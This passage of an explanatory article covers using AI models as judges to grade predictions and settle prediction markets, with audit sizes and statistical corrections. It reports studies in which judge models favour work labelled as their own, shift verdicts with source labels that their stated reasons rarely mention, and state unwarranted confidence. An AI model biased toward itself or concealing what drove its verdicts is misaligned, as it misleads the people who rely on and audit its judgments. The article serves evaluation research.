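2. They record these choices on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, before trading opens.
3. Traders read them and decide whether to bet.
4. After the event, the model runs with that prompt, and its verdict decides who gets paid.

This would stop people from voting on their own bets, which was one of the worst features of the Polymarket peace-deal dispute. But the proposal is untested, and Hall recommends starting with low-stakes contracts to find out which models and prompts work.

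People can still tamper with the sources a locked model uses. Hall cites a prediction market on territory in Ukraine that depended on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result. People could also plant news stories for a model to find. Relying on several independent sources makes such tampering harder.

A locked model also keeps its flaws. Hall replies that traders can allow for a known bias, so the judge only has to be predictable. That may make the bet fair, but the market price then becomes a forecast of the model's answer, which may differ from what actually happens.

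Under a strict commitment to the locked model's verdict, the losing side can't appeal. Gemini once invented a $9.5 billion acquisition while grading a blogger's predictions, and an answer like that would decide who got paid. Hall accepts that people will have to decide how to handle obviously wrong answers, but doesn't say whether they could overturn a payment. If they could, that would restore some of the human discretion that the proposal is meant to remove. Researchers can handle errors more easily by publishing the locked model's verdicts and then listing every correction with the reason for it.

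The commitment should also cover the number of runs and the voting rule, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. It can't keep web search results from changing. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, repeated thousands of searches about three months later and found that the top three results overlapped by only 40% to 47% on average. Their AI judge's error rate barely changed, but graders should still save copies of the retrieved pages so that others can check the verdicts.

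Anyone tuning the judge's prompt should use predictions that won't appear in the later audit. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns that adjusting the prompt after looking over even a few disagreements fits the judge to those items, so an audit that includes them will underestimate the judge's errors.

### Hiding the forecast and the forecaster

Lehner's graders never saw how likely the author thought an event was. An AI judge shouldn't see this or the forecaster's name either.

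Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked three current models to rate the writing in four documents from 0 to 10, changing only the author named in the filename. Across 10,944 ratings, the average effects were below 0.3 points, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's average rating of one document moved by as much as 0.85 points depending on the filename. Claude rated two documents about half a point lower when the filename named Claude instead of a rival model, and rated another 0.75 points higher, so subtracting the average bias would make some scores worse.

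Political topics can produce much larger effects. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements under ten descriptions of the source. DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the prompt attributed the statement to "a person" and at 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China".

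If AI systems are among the forecasters, their names need to be hidden too. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models gave higher scores to work labeled as their own, regardless of who had produced it. The preference disappeared without the labels.

Reading a judge's explanations is a poor way to catch this bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels such as "expert" and "human" changed models' verdicts, but the models rarely mentioned the labels in their written reasons.

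None of these experiments used forecasts, so the evidence for blinding is indirect, but blinding takes very little work. The person preparing the list can remove names and probabilities and keep the surrounding text, which a grader may need, as with Heinlein's essay on space travel. Blinding will sometimes fail, because a model may recognize a famous prediction from its wording.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

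Using different models and prompts is worthwhile partly because their disagreements help people find the grades that need checking. A panel of models is a weaker substitute for human graders than it seems, because nine models can provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

Each judge also needs a "cannot decide" option, with separate boxes for missing evidence and unclear wording. Badshah and colleagues tested a more formal way for an AI judge to abstain. The judge first checks an answer to a factual question without searching the web. If the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false" are too close, it searches the web and tries again, and it abstains if they are still too close. The researchers set both cutoffs using questions with known answers, to keep the error rate among the remaining verdicts below a chosen limit.

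The error rate stayed within the limit in every setup Badshah and colleagues tried. With the limit at 20%, one small model could judge 5% of the answers in a difficult set from memory and 74% with web searches. With the limit at 5%, it abstained on almost all of them. They didn't test what happens when people judge the answers a model abstains on. The method also needs examples with correct verdicts, so it can't be used to work out how often a judge should abstain on predictions without them.

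A model's stated confidence is unreliable. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its average stated confidence was 91 out of 100 when the descriptions contained no useful information, but 15 when they were so detailed that the predictions were almost exactly right.

Lail also distinguishes uncertainty due to the judge's limited information about what people would say from uncertainty due to disagreement among people. More human verdicts can remove only the first kind. Lail tested this on sentence pairs that 100 people had labeled. Sending people the tenth of the items with the most uncertainty of the first kind removed 83% more error than sending them the tenth with the most total uncertainty. However, choosing the items with the fewest human labels worked almost as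 well.

If the AI models disagree about a fact, one careful person may be enough to grade the prediction. If they disagree about the meaning of a word, several people should grade it, and the published result should show how their grades were divided.

If people review only the questions on which the judges disagree, they will miss errors that all the judges share. In Kota's test on Kalshi questions, accuracy would have risen from 83% to only about 90% even if people had settled every disagreement correctly.

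### Auditing a random sample

An audit sample is a random subset of the verdicts that people check independently. It has to include unanimous verdicts as well as splits. The number of checks needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected error rate and d is the margin of error, at 95% confidence. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456 checks. The table uses the 13 minutes per question from FutureSearch's audit.

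| Margin of error | Checks | Hours for one person | Hours for two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±4 points | 114 | 25 | 49 |
| ±3 points | 203 | 44 | 88 |
| ±2 points | 456 | 99 | 198 |
| ±1 point | 1,825 | 395 | 791 |

Fewer checks are enough if the aim is only to learn the error rate on one list. FutureSearch's three Gemini agents were unanimous on 1,368 questions, and someone could estimate the error rate on those to within two percentage points by checking about 340 of them. In about 100 hours, one person could do that and review all 131 questions on which the agents disagreed.

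At least two people should check each verdict, because auditors make mistakes too. If a resolver is wrong 5% of the time and a lone auditor is independently wrong 3% of the time, the audit will show an error rate of 7.7%. With two auditors, most of their mistakes will show up as disagreements, which a third person can settle. The auditors shouldn't see the AI judge's verdict or reasoning, since either could influence them.

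Some researchers already do audits on this scale. For *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, at least two people graded each of 300 answers, and a third settled disagreements. The AI judge was right on 92.7% of the answers. For *AgentAbstain* (2026), three people decided whether an AI agent had declined to act in each of 200 cases, and they were unanimous on 91.5%. The AI judge differed from the majority in four cases, each time wrongly finding that the agent had declined.

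If a judge is equally likely to err in either direction, four errors will all go the same way one time in eight. So even 200 checks may not show which direction the judge errs in more often if they find only four errors.

### Correcting the total

Suppose an AI judge marks 60% of a futurist's predictions true. To correct this figure, one needs two rates from the audit. Sensitivity is the share of predictions that came true that the judge marks true. Specificity is the share of predictions that didn't come true that the judge marks false. Then

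corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected share of true predictions is (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.55 / 0.85, or about 65%. The raw figure of 60% was too low because the judge wrongly rejected more predictions than it wrongly accepted.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which comes from a 1978 paper on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Like Ferro's correction of the Brier score, the formula can't show which verdicts were wrong.

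#### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need the two rates. It measures how far the judge's total was off in the audit sample and adjusts the rest by the same amount:

corrected share = judge's share on unaudited predictions − (judge's share in the audit − people's share in the audit)

Suppose the AI judge marked 60% of the unaudited predictions true. In the audit, it marked 59% true and people marked 64% true. The corrected share for the unaudited predictions is then 60 + (64 − 59) = 65%.

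Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this method is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity formula when samples are large. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they track people's verdicts poorly. Their formulas give these margins for the judge above if people audit 200 of 1,000 predictions, treating the list as a sample from a larger body of predictions:

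| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| People's 200 verdicts alone | ±6.6 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | ±6.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.4 points |

With PPI++, 800 extra AI verdicts make 200 human verdicts only about as informative as 440. With the sensitivity and specificity formula, the extra verdicts can make the estimate less accurate than the human verdicts alone would. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the formula to beat the human verdicts alone.

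Prediction-powered inference gives wrong estimates if true predictions are more common in the audit sample than on the rest of the list. Lee and colleagues show that their formula still works in that case, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Auditing one futurist and reusing the rates for others relies on that assumption.

Each forecaster needs a separate audit, because an AI judge might grade a precise futurist more accurately than a vague one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly using the same error rates for everyone can fail. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. An AI judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. The judge graded Qwen's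 answers much more accurately than Gemma's. With a separate audit for each model, the correction method PPI++ put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 points.

The correction matters even when the AI judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could produce a statistically significant difference between two equally good groups 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Grading more items wouldn't remove the bias. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human verdicts for each group in a comparison.

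All these methods treat people's final verdicts as correct. Researchers have tested the methods in simulations and on AI benchmarks, where that assumption is often reasonable. When predictions are indeterminate, the corrected total only estimates what these particular auditors would have decided. To account for this, auditors can give one verdict under a strict reading and another under a generous one, so that the total can be corrected separately for each reading.

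### What to report

Arawjo and Fiedler both provide checklists for studies that use AI judges. Adapted to predictions, and with a few additions, they suggest that a published grading should include:

- the original wording of each prediction, the criteria applied to it, and when the graders wrote them
- the exact model versions, prompts, number of runs and voting rule, with saved copies of the evidence
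- whether the graders could see the forecast or the forecaster's name
- the number of unanimous, split and "cannot decide" verdicts, and the reason for each annulment
- how the researchers drew the audit sample, who checked it, and how often the auditors agreed before discussing their verdicts
- a table of the judge's verdicts against the auditors', with sensitivity and specificity for each forecaster
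- the raw total, the corrected total with its confidence interval, and the method of correction
- the forecaster's score under both the strict and the generous reading
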